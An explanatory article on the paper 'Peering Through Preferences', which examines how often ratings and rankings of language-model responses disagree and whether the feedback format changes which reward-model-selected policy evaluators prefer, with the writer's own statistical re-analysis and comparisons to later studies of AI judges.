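# "Peering Through Preferences": ratings versus rankings as feedback for aligning language models

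## What did the paper set out to test, and how did it collect its feedback?

Developers train chatbots partly on judgments by people or other AI systems of how good a model's responses are. These judgments usually take one of two forms. In a rating, the judge reads one response and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 7. In a ranking, the judge reads two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one, or calls a tie. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked whether the two forms yield the same preferences, and whether the choice between them affects the models that developers build and test.

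The three computer scientists, all at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that ratings and rankings of the same pairs of responses disagreed about 60% of the time, for both human judges and an AI judge. Evaluation also favoured the model built on the same form of feedback, though only slightly when the evaluation used ratings. Bansal and colleagues presented the work as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

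### How feedback trains a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness that a computer could optimise directly, so developers use judgments of actual responses instead.

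The developer first samples several responses from the model to each of many instructions. Judges rate or rank the responses, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give any response a numerical score that fits those judgments. The reward model can then score new responses without the judges. The developer can use these scores to train the original model towards higher-scoring responses. A simpler option is to leave the original model unchanged, sample many responses to each instruction and return the one with the highest score. Bansal and colleagues did this in their main experiments.

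*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern version of this method, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the behaviour they preferred, usually within three to five seconds. The difference between the reward model's scores for two clips predicted how likely a person was to prefer one to the other, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how likely each is to win. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found them easier for people to provide than absolute scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people want.

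Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and OpenAI trained the model directly on them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on those rankings. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The contractors also rated the overall quality of individual responses from 1 to 7, but OpenAI used these ratings to evaluate models, not to train the reward model.

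Developers still commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary data, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bansal and colleagues argued that before 2023, researchers had mostly worked on better training algorithms or on richer, more expensive feedback, and that no one had systematically compared the two cheap forms, ratings and rankings.

### What each form of judgment records

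Bansal and colleagues call each way of collecting judgments a feedback protocol. In their rating protocol, the judge scores a response y to an instruction x with a whole number a(x, y) from 1 to 7. In their ranking protocol, the judge sees x with two responses and chooses "response 1", "response 2" or "equal".

A rating records how good a response is. If most of a model's responses score 2, the developer learns that the model is poor. Rankings of the same responses would show only which of two poor answers was less bad, and as Lambert notes, the preferred answer need not be correct. But ratings are hard to assign. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare. A reader may be unsure whether it deserves a 5 or a 6, yet find it easy to say which of two such poems is better.

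A ranking does not record how much better one response is than another. Two of the paper's examples look identical in the ranking data, with response 1 preferred in both, but the gaps between their ratings differ. The first was a question about Manchester United's all-time leading goalscorer. One response correctly named Wayne Rooney and the other named a "Sir. Ralph Chapman" with 414 goals, and raters gave them 7 and 1. The second was a task that called for a restaurant listing in plain English. Both responses were usable, but one described an English restaurant as "English-speaking" and got the price range wrong, and raters gave them 6 and 4.

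Some developers collect graded comparisons, in which the judge also indicates how much better the preferred response is. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early Claude models, which has no tie option. The number of points and the presence of a tie option both affect the data. Developers usually reduce these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before they train a reward model, which discards the information about how much better the preferred response was.

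### Instructions, responses and judges

Bansal and colleagues began with about 5,200 instructions from three sources. They drew 4,000 at random from Dolly, a set of 15,000 prompts and answers written by people, and added 252 expert-written instructions from the user-oriented part of Self-Instruct. For the remaining 1,000, they chose 100 tasks from Super-NI, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks, and took ten instances of each. They selected tasks that call for more than a yes or no, such as writing a question about a given scenario. The instructions are therefore mostly open-ended, and the authors caution that their findings might differ for mathematics or code, where a step is either right or wrong.

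They then sampled five responses to each instruction from Alpaca-7B, a small model that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA-7B on 52,000 instructions with responses. They capped each response at 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so some broke off mid-sentence, and some raters marked these down. Both responses in every pair came from the same model, so judges must often have chosen between responses of similar quality.

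The main judge was GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. Bansal and colleagues chose it because it was easier to access than GPT-4 and cost a twentieth as much. Both it and Alpaca date from 2023, so the paper's exact figures describe judges and responses of that generation. To collect human judgments, the researchers randomly selected 500 of the pairs that GPT-3.5-Turbo had ranked and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Four workers ranked each pair, and four others rated each of the 1,000 responses in those pairs.

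| Judge | Protocol | Material | Judgments | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Ratings | 24,600 responses | 24,600 | $150 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Rankings | 46,500 pairs | 46,500, from two queries each | $600 |
| 13 workers | Ratings | 1,000 responses | 4,000 | $1,000 for all human judgments |
| 13 other workers | Rankings | 500 pairs | 2,000 | (in the $1,000 above) |

The AI rankings cost four times as much as the AI ratings because five responses need only five ratings but form ten pairs, and the authors queried the model twice about each pair. A single query cost about 0.6 cents under either protocol. Human judgments cost about 17 cents each, which pays for roughly half a minute of work at the workers' wage of $18 an hour. Bansal and colleagues had too little human data to train reward models, and used it only for analysis.

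### From two ratings to a preference

To compare the two protocols, the paper converts each pair of ratings into a ranking. It treats the response with the higher score as the preferred one and equal scores as a tie. Two responses that both score 5 therefore count as tied, even though no rater saw them together.

The scores did not spread very widely, which makes such ties more likely. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo each scored about 80% of the responses above 4. People gave many responses a perfect 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a 7 to fewer than 5% and scored most responses 5 or 6, which leaves little room to separate two decent answers.

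Four workers judged each item in the human data, and Bansal and colleagues combined the judgments of three of them, chosen at random. In the paper's examples, the combined rating is the mean of the three scores, rounded to a whole number, so scores of 5, 7 and 7 become 6. If the researchers rounded every combined rating this way, some small differences between responses will have become ties.

### Differences between the two set-ups

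Bansal and colleagues used the same responses for rating and ranking, and told all judges to consider the same broad criteria of accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. But more than the form of the question changed between the two, so the comparison is not as clean as it could be.

The human raters and the human rankers were separate groups of 13 people. When the ratings and the ranking of a pair of responses disagree, the cause may be the form of the question or an ordinary difference of opinion between the two groups.

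GPT-3.5-Turbo was the AI judge under both protocols, but its prompts differed in more than the kind of answer required. The authors instructed it to think step by step before giving a rating, but to give its ranking as only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)", with no other text. Reasoning before answering can change an AI judge's verdicts. In tests of pairwise judging, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports fewer cases of extreme sensitivity to response order when the judge answered without reasoning first. Some of the disagreement between GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and its rankings could therefore come from the reasoning step.

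The ranking prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo also offered no tie, while human rankers could select "Equally Good/Bad", with a note to use the option sparingly. The ties in the model's rankings come from a check for position bias, a judge's tendency to change its choice when the order of the two responses is swapped. Bansal and colleagues showed the model every pair in both orders. They recorded its choice if it chose the same response both times and "equal" if it didn't.

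This was a common procedure. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of AI judges, traces it to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) and takes a flip as a sign that the judge cannot confidently tell the two responses apart. That is plausible for close pairs, but a flip can equally come from a bias toward whichever response comes first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested judges on pairs of similar answers, both sampled from GPT-3.5, and found that most judges favoured the first position. Bansal and colleagues' pairs are much the same, since each contains two samples from one model.

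Newer judges also change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped, though some do so far more often than others. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. The two verdicts differed in 25.3% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. The number of "ties" that this method produces therefore depends heavily on the judge as well as on the responses. An AI tie in the ranking data means that the judge's verdict was unstable, whereas one in the ratings data means that both responses received the same score.

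### Agreement within each protocol

Judges who use the same protocol also disagree with one another, which limits how closely two protocols could be expected to match. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement among the human rankers, with half credit for some ties. The half credit raises the agreement expected by chance. Two people picking at random among the three options would match a third of the time, but they would score about 56% if they got half credit whenever only one of them called a tie.

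Ouyang and colleagues reported more agreement among the contractors who ranked responses for InstructGPT. The rate was 72.6% for those who supplied the training data and 77.3% for a second group, whom OpenAI had hired without a screening test. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the methods of counting differ, but it suggests that the Mechanical Turk rankings are relatively noisy, perhaps because the workers were less careful or the responses in each pair were closer in quality.

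Two people who rated the same response differed by 1.08 points on average, slightly more than the smallest gap the conversion rule counts as a preference. If one rater gives a response a 5 and another gives a different response a 4, the first response may be better or the first rater may be more generous, and the rule treats both cases alike. Averaging over three workers reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

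## How often do ratings and rankings disagree, and why?

Bansal and colleagues found that the preference implied by two responses' ratings differed from their ranking on 58% of pairs when GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the feedback and 59.4% when people did. (Their introduction swaps the two figures.) They call this disagreement the feedback inconsistency problem. A pair counts as consistent only if both protocols favor the same response or both give a tie.

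The tables show the percentage of all pairs that fell into each combination. The protocols agreed on the pairs along the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 42,000 pairs:

| | Ranking: response 1 | Ranking: response 2 | Ranking: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: response 1 | 7.4% | 4.5% | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| Ratings: response 2 | 4.4% | 6.9% | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Ratings: tie | 14.7% | 15.0% | 27.7% | 57.4% |
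| Total | 26.5% | 26.4% | 47.1% | 100% |

People, 500 pairs:

| | Ranking: response 1 | Ranking: response 2 | Ranking: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: response 1 | 13.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% | 29.1% |
| Ratings: response 2 | 6.4% | 14.2% | 9.3% | 30.0% |
| Ratings: tie | 12.4% | 15.1% | 13.3% | 40.8% |
| Total | 32.0% | 37.1% | 30.9% | 100% |

### Most disagreements involve a tie

Judges rarely reversed their preference when the form of the question changed, although a disagreement rate near 60% might suggest that they usually did. The breakdown below and the calculations after it use the numbers in the two tables but do not appear in the paper.

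| Outcome | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Both protocols favour the same response | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| One gives a tie, the other a preference | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The protocols favour opposite responses | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues wrote that 60% of the data can yield "contradictory preferences", but in most of these cases one protocol gave a tie and the other a preference. When both gave a preference, they favoured the same response in 66% of the pairs judged by humans and 62% of those judged by AI, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

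Rankers were only slightly more likely to call a tie when the two responses had equal ratings. Humans called a tie on 33% of pairs with equal ratings and 30% of pairs with unequal ratings. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the shares were 48% and 46%. If a tie meant that two responses were about equally good, ties in the ratings and rankings should mostly fall on the same pairs.

One reason is that a judge can give two responses the same score even when it can tell them apart in a direct comparison. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100, and the model used only about 20 different values. On a set of 7,000 pairs, its separate scores tied 59.8% of the time, while its direct comparisons tied 3.9%. The scores tied on 3,662 pairs for which the dataset's reference scores favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared those responses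 directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy.

Other AI judges' scores also cluster near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that two judges gave average scores between 7 and 8, even to rejected responses. Agreement with GPT-4's preferences reached 92.6% in one case when ties counted as correct, and was much lower when they did not.

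Ties that come from swapping the order of the responses can indicate how close the responses are. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested AI judges on pairs of search results and found more ties as the gap in relevance narrowed. Excluding ties, every judge was right more than 85% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ties in the Bansal data look less informative, perhaps because nearly all the pairs were close, or because of position bias.

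### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who answered at random would still agree on some pairs, and they would agree more often if both called many ties. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It equals (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of judgments were unrelated. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

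For people, p_o is 0.406. Ratings gave a tie on 40.8% of pairs and rankings on 30.9%, so if the two were unrelated, both would give a tie on 0.408 × 0.309 = 0.126 of pairs. The same calculation gives 0.291 × 0.320 = 0.093 for response 1 and 0.300 × 0.371 = 0.111 for response 2. The sum, p_e, is 0.330, so kappa is (0.406 − 0.330) / (1 − 0.330), or about 0.11. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, p_o is 0.420 and p_e is 0.383, so kappa is about 0.06.

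Both values are close to zero. But this version of kappa is strict, because it counts a tie against a slight preference as complete disagreement. Among the pairs where neither protocol gave a tie, kappa rises to about 0.32 for people and 0.23 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ratings and rankings therefore agree somewhat more than chance on which response is better, but barely more than chance on which pairs are tied.

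### How much of this is ordinary disagreement?

The human raters and rankers were different people, so some of the 59.4% disagreement may come from differences between people rather than from the form of the question. Bansal and colleagues did not have a second panel rank the same pairs, which would have helped to separate the two. If two ranking panels also disagreed on more than half of the pairs, the switch from rating to ranking would explain little of the disagreement.

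The paper's data allow a rough comparison with ordinary disagreement among rankers. Human rankers agreed 62.7% of the time when a fourth ranker was compared with the combined verdict of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, human ratings and rankings agree 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). The raters' combined verdict thus matched the rankers' about as well as one more ranker did. This comparison makes the ratings look better than they should, because a single ranker is noisier than a panel of three, and two full panels of rankers would probably have agreed more. Even so, much of the disagreement between human ratings and rankings could be ordinary disagreement between people.

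Judges who all use rankings disagree less when they are more careful. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* describes a test in which 20 graduate-level annotators compared answers to 50 questions. Different people saw the two answers in each pair in opposite orders, and their verdicts differed on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of varying ability and on 33.2% when one model wrote them all. These annotators spent about ten minutes on each of the harder pairs, while the Mechanical Turk workers were paid for about half a minute per judgment.

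Differences between people cannot explain the AI judge's disagreements, because GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both the ratings and the rankings, though with different prompts. The disagreement rate varied little with temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Across three temperature settings, the standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points. Ratings and rankings disagreed on 54% of pairs for a later version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and on 50% for GPT-4, each with a margin of error of about four points. GPT-4, the stronger judge, was more consistent, but Bansal and colleagues don't break down its disagreements, so it may have reversed fewer preferences or called fewer ties.

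They also drew three of the four workers for each human judgment, repeated this four times, and found a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Any two draws share at least two workers, so the small spread is weak evidence of how a new group would have answered.

### Rating both responses side by side

Unlike a rater, a ranker sees both responses at once and compares them instead of scoring each one. To isolate the effect of seeing both responses, Bansal and colleagues also had judges score each response from 1 to 7 with both in view. The preferences implied by these scores disagreed with those implied by the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs.

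Bansal and colleagues suggest that judges attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. The result fits that explanation, since the scale stayed the same and the disagreement was as large as before. It also fits random variation in the judgments, because a second round of separate ratings might have disagreed with the first almost as often.

The paper does not specify whether people or an AI gave the side-by-side scores, or how closely those scores matched the rankings. A close match would have suggested that the disagreement between ratings and rankings comes from seeing both responses together, rather than from giving a ranking instead of a score.

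### Are the disputed pairs closer in quality?

Bansal and colleagues argue that two responses are closer in quality when their ratings and ranking disagree than when they agree. Among pairs that people rated unequally, the average gap between the two scores was 1.58 points when the ranking favoured the higher-rated response, 1.28 when it favoured the lower-rated one and 1.29 when it was a tie. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the corresponding gaps were 1.22, 1.12 and 1.12.

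These differences go in the expected direction, but they are small. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave whole-number scores, so unequal scores differ by at least one point. An average gap of 1.12 therefore means that at least 88% of the inconsistent pairs differed by exactly one point. Even among the consistent pairs, at least 78% did. Two people who rated the same response differed by about as much.

The rankers' votes also support the closeness explanation. Bansal and colleagues counted each vote as +1, −1 or 0 and combined the four votes on each pair, so divided votes produced a low score. Consistent pairs averaged 0.50 and inconsistent pairs averaged 0.36.

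Ratings and rankings tend to disagree when two responses are close in quality, but this pattern doesn't establish why. Noisy judges will often disagree on close pairs by chance. Judges with different standards will also disagree mostly on close pairs, because a clearly better response wins by almost any standard. Bansal and colleagues favour the explanation that judges apply different standards, but the rating gaps and votes fit noise just as well.

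### Do raters and rankers look for different things?

To find out what workers cared about, Bansal and colleagues asked them to explain their judgments of 100 responses to 50 instructions. Again, different workers gave the ratings and the rankings.

One instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question that used the word "peeling". The question had to contain one blank, mention PersonX and PersonY once each, have PersonX as its answer and run to between 15 and 30 words. Neither response included a blank. Response 1 was a question about which of two people was better at peeling oranges, followed by a statement that PersonX was the expert. Response 2 was a longer story in which PersonX peels an orange and PersonY asks for a sip of the juice, followed by a question about who was peeling the orange and its answer.

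Two of the three rankers preferred response 2. One thought it made more sense and was easy to answer, and the other liked the riddle and found response 1 boring. The third chose response 1 because response 2 gave away its own answer. The raters favoured response 1, giving it scores of 4, 4 and 5, against 2, 1 and 2 for response 2. They listed the rules in the instruction that response 2 broke, such as the word limit and the ban on repeating the names.

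This example contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that people rate denser responses higher but prefer accuracy when comparing two responses. Here the rankers chose the denser response, and the raters penalised it for breaking the rules. The body of the paper also describes the example this way.

A second example also conflicts with the abstract. The model had to explain what the video game series Age of Empires was, given a long passage about it. Response 1 summarised the passage, while response 2 copied it almost word for word until it hit the length limit. All three rankers preferred the copy because it was more detailed. Raters gave the summary an average of 5 and the copy an average of 4, and one rater complained that the copy "simply copies the input and is truncated".

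The only other inconsistent example in the paper looks more like noise. The task was to write a question about how often an event happens, using a sentence about a counter-attack by Dayak warriors, and both responses were acceptable. Two of the three rankers preferred response 1, but raters gave it scores of 6, 7 and 5, compared with 7, 6 and 7 for response 2. If one of those two rankers had chosen response 2, the pair would have counted as consistent.

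The word counts do not suggest that people generally preferred denser responses. The responses that human rankers preferred and those they rejected both averaged 49.5 words, with almost the same number of unique words. Responses that people rated 2 averaged 45.4 words and those they rated 7 averaged 48.3, but the average did not rise steadily between those ratings. Length is a crude measure of density, but a strong preference for density in either ratings or rankings should have shown up in these averages.

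The peeling and Age of Empires examples suggest a different pattern, in which raters check a response against the instruction, while rankers compare it with the other response and may overlook faults a rater would penalise. This is plausible, but two examples cannot establish it, and Bansal and colleagues did not count how often each kind of reason appeared.

The evidence that AI judges shift their standards is firmer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced SAGE, a test of AI judges with 650 questions and six answers to each. The researchers suspected that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question, which they call "situational preference". When the judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, inconsistency between verdicts on the same pair in swapped order fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed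 to turn the verdicts into a coherent ranking fell by 11.0%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to cause some of the inconsistency, though most of it remained. The experiment covered only pairwise judgments, so it doesn't show whether a fixed rubric would bring ratings and rankings closer together.

### Newer judges on easy and hard pairs

The SAGE researchers also compared direct scoring with pairwise comparison for 13 AI judges. In the easy set, the six answers to each question came from models ranging from the strong Gemini-2.5-Pro to the tiny Llama-3.2-1B. In the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six, much as Alpaca wrote every response in Bansal and colleagues' data.

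| Judge | Formats agree, easy set | Formats agree, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat (highest on both sets) | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude-3-Haiku (lowest on the easy set) | 46.2% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (lowest on the hard set) | 53.1% | 20.2% |

Every judge did worse on the hard set, which supports the link between closeness and disagreement. GPT-5-Chat's 41.5% is close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 42% in 2023, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. In SAGE, the judge scored each answer twice, and the formats counted as agreeing if the answer with the higher average score also won the direct comparison. The researchers do not explain how they handled equal averages or tied comparisons.

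Ties probably lowered the agreement rate. If a judge always picked a winner and its ratings and rankings were unrelated, they would still agree about half the time, but all 13 judges fell below 50% on the hard set. Some of the drop in agreement from easy to hard pairs could come from more frequent ties rather than reversed preferences. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports the same conflict between scores and comparisons, and attributes most contradictions among pairwise verdicts to ties.

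### When do close pairs matter?

If disagreement occurs mostly in closely matched pairs, it may do little harm to an overall ranking. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue this in *Pair Difficulty Matters* using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking. The model gives each item a strength θ, and item i beats item j with probability σ(θ_i − θ_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

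If two items differ in strength by 0.1, the stronger one should win 52.5% of the time, so a reversed verdict is unsurprising. If they differ by 3, the stronger one should win about 95% of the time, and a loss is about 20 times less likely than a win. Reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the data, by exactly the difference in strength. Errors on pairs that are far apart in strength therefore distort the ranking much more than errors on close pairs.

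Brocai and Becker tested six small AI judges on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human grades. On the readability texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict on only 22% of pairs when their order was swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their overall rankings matched the teachers' almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across both sets of texts, consistency on distant pairs correlated strongly with ranking accuracy (0.90), while consistency on close pairs correlated only weakly with it (0.25).

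The experiments measured changes in verdicts within pairwise judging, so applying them to ratings versus rankings is an inference. Brocai and Becker also note that their results on school texts may not hold for chatbot answers, and that close pairs matter more when a leaderboard compares systems of similar ability.

Close pairs also matter when a developer wants the best of several answers to one prompt, because the judge has fewer easy comparisons between very good and very bad texts. Landesberg measured this on 5,000 prompts with four answers each, mostly from versions of the same model. The scores given by the judge, GPT-5, correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 was better at telling which prompts tended to get good answers than which answer to a given prompt was best. Choosing the answer it scored highest achieved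 only 21.0% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

In a pilot with 24 prompts, where a single model wrote all the candidates, the figure was 2.2%. The pilot is too small to give a reliable estimate, but Bansal and colleagues' main experiments also involved choosing among responses from one model, with 64 to choose from. Their reward models learned from thousands of judgments, which could average out random errors but not a consistent difference between what raters and rankers favor.

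## Does the choice of protocol change which aligned model looks better?

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the protocol affects the resulting model by training one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. They used each reward model to choose responses to new instructions, then had people and GPT-3.5-Turbo evaluate the chosen responses under both protocols.

"Peering Through Preferences" reports an "evaluation inconsistency": evaluating with one protocol favours the model trained on feedback from that protocol. The human results support only half of this claim. When people ranked responses, they preferred the rankings-trained model by about six points, but when they rated responses, the two models were nearly tied. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator, the preferred model did change with the protocol, but GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training feedback.

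### The two reward models

The ratings reward model, f, gives each response y to an instruction x a number f(x, y). The function σ from the Bradley–Terry model, known as the sigmoid, turns this number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers also rescaled the ratings from 1–7 to 0–1, and trained the model to minimise the average squared difference between the two:

(σ(f(x, y)) − a′)², where a′ is the rescaled rating.

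If the 1–7 rating scale is rescaled linearly to 0–1, a response rated 6 has a′ = 5/6, or about 0.83. A reward model that outputs 0 for this response predicts σ(0) = 0.5, and its loss is (0.5 − 0.83)², or about 0.11. If training raises the output to 1, the prediction becomes 0.73 and the loss falls to about 0.01.

The rankings reward model, g, learns from pairs. Its loss for a pair in which the judge preferred y_a to y_b is

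−log σ(g(x, y_a) − g(x, y_b)).

The sigmoid of the difference in scores is the probability that the model assigns to the judge's choice, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the preferred response scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, this probability is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give a loss of 0.31, because the loss depends only on the difference.

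This loss can't use ties, so the researchers dropped them. GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked about 47% of the 46,500 pairs as ties, which leaves roughly 24,600 for training. That is close to the number of rated responses, all of which the ratings model could use.

The two reward models' scores are on different scales, but this doesn't matter for choosing a response. As Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, a reward model used for this purpose only has to put responses in the right order. Any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves the same response on top, so if the two reward models choose different responses, they must have learned different orderings.

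### Best-of-64 and the win rate

The researchers built both reward models by adapting Alpaca-7B with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small number of added weights. For evaluation they used 553 new instructions: 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna.

Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses of up to 200 tokens for each instruction. Each reward model scored all 64, and the researchers kept the response it scored highest. They call this a Best-of-64 policy (a policy is any system that maps an instruction to a response). For the base model, they picked one of the 64 at random. The three policies therefore differ only in how they choose among Alpaca's responses.

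Evaluators compared each chosen response with one from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In the rankings evaluation they saw both responses and chose between them. In the ratings evaluation they scored each response separately, and the higher score won. The win rate under either protocol is

(wins + ½ × ties) / number of instructions.

A policy with 200 wins, 100 ties and 253 losses would have a win rate of 250/553, or 45.2%.

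### What people preferred

| Policy | Win rate under rankings | Gain over base under rankings | Gain over base under ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.9% | – | – |
| Best-of-64, trained on ratings | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Best-of-64, trained on rankings | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Human evaluators judged that both kinds of AI feedback improved on a random choice. This is plausible, since GPT-3.5-Turbo's rankings had matched the combined verdict of three people 60.5% of the time, almost as often as a fourth person's did (62.7%).

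The rankings-trained policy led by 5.9 points under rankings and trailed by 0.7 points under ratings. A rough calculation, not in the paper, shows how much of this could be chance. With 553 instructions and a win rate near 45%, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 553), or about 2.1 points. The difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 3.0 points, so its 95% interval extends roughly six points either way. This somewhat overstates the error because ties reduce the variance and both policies answered the same instructions.

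By this estimate, the 5.9-point lead is on the edge of statistical significance, while the 0.7-point deficit is less than a quarter of a standard error. The human evidence shows that the rankings-trained policy's advantage disappears under ratings, but it doesn't show a clear reversal. Bansal and colleagues claim only this much in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they describe each protocol as favouring the policy trained on that kind of feedback.

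The lead changed by 6.6 points between the two evaluations, but the standard error of that change is up to about 4.2 points, so the lead may have disappeared by chance.

Another possibility is that rankings produced the better policy and the ratings evaluation was too coarse to detect it. Counting equal scores as half a win pulls every win rate towards 50%, and so does random error in the scores. This error can be large with AI judges. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports a test where judges scored each response ten times, and at least 20% of scores differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response.

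If the ratings evaluation halved every gain, the ratings-trained policy would have gained about 2.7 points and the rankings-trained policy 5.6. The actual gains were 5.0 and 4.3, each within one standard error of the prediction. The human results are therefore compatible with a ratings evaluation that shrinks the differences between policies but has no bias toward ratings-trained models.

### Checks with an AI judge

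The paper's further checks show a more consistent pattern. The table gives percentage win rates against DaVinci-003, with the higher of each pair in bold.

| Check | Rankings evaluation: trained on ratings | Rankings evaluation: trained on rankings | Ratings evaluation: trained on ratings | Ratings evaluation: trained on rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant instructions | 46.7 | **52.6** | **47.0** | 43.5 |
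| Anthropic helpfulness instructions | 45.1 | **48.8** | **47.0** | 46.8 |
| Vicuna instructions | 48.6 | **54.3** | **44.3** | 38.1 |
| Fine-tuning on selected responses | 42.0 | **43.3** | **44.0** | 43.0 |
| RoBERTa reward models | 43.9 | **47.3** | **47.7** | 42.0 |
| Ratings converted to pairs | 45 | **47.3** | **46** | 42.0 |

Each policy wins under its own protocol in every row. The first three rows split the main experiment by source of instructions and make it unlikely that a single source produced the whole effect. But they omit the 156 Koala instructions, and the paper doesn't name the judge. The samples are small, especially the 80 Vicuna instructions, and the ratings-trained policy's lead on the Anthropic instructions was only 0.2 points.

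In the fine-tuning check, the researchers tested whether the effect depends on choosing among 64 responses during evaluation. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses to each of 5,000 instructions, and each reward model selected the best ones. The researchers trained a copy of Alpaca-7B on each selection, and each copy then gave a single response to every test instruction. The leads were 1.3 points under rankings and 1.0 under ratings, both well within sampling error, so this check does not show whether the effect carries over to a fine-tuned model.

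The result is stronger when the reward model is RoBERTa-Large, a smaller and older kind of language model. The lead swung by 9.1 points between the two evaluations, about twice the standard error even on the cautious estimate above. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on using Alpaca as the reward model.

The last check addresses the most obvious technical explanation, that the policies differed because of their loss functions rather than the kind of feedback. The researchers converted the ratings into pairs, dropped the 57.4% that were tied, and trained a RoBERTa model on the rest with the same loss as for rankings. The policy trained on actual rankings led the one trained on converted ratings by 2.3 points under rankings evaluation and trailed it by 4 under ratings evaluation. Changing the loss while keeping the ratings data moved the ratings policy's win rates by less than two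 points (from 43.9% to 45% under rankings and from 47.7% to 46% under ratings). The loss function is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though the 6.3-point swing between the two evaluations is only about one and a half standard errors.

The last two checks use the same rankings-trained RoBERTa policy, so they are not independent. If that policy happened to do unusually badly under ratings, the pattern would appear in both rows.

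### The judge that also supplied the training data

GPT-3.5-Turbo provided all the feedback for the reward models and also judged the fine-tuning and RoBERTa checks, so the results are partly circular. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings learns to predict which responses GPT-3.5-Turbo will rate highly. Using that prediction to pick the best of 64 responses should produce responses that GPT-3.5-Turbo rates highly. The same holds for rankings.

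If this explanation is right, the pattern need not reflect a general difference between ratings and rankings. The prompts also differed in whether GPT-3.5-Turbo reasoned before it answered, and tendencies in its answers under either prompt could have passed into the reward model. Two ranking prompts with different wording might have produced the same crossover, but Bansal and colleagues did not run that comparison.

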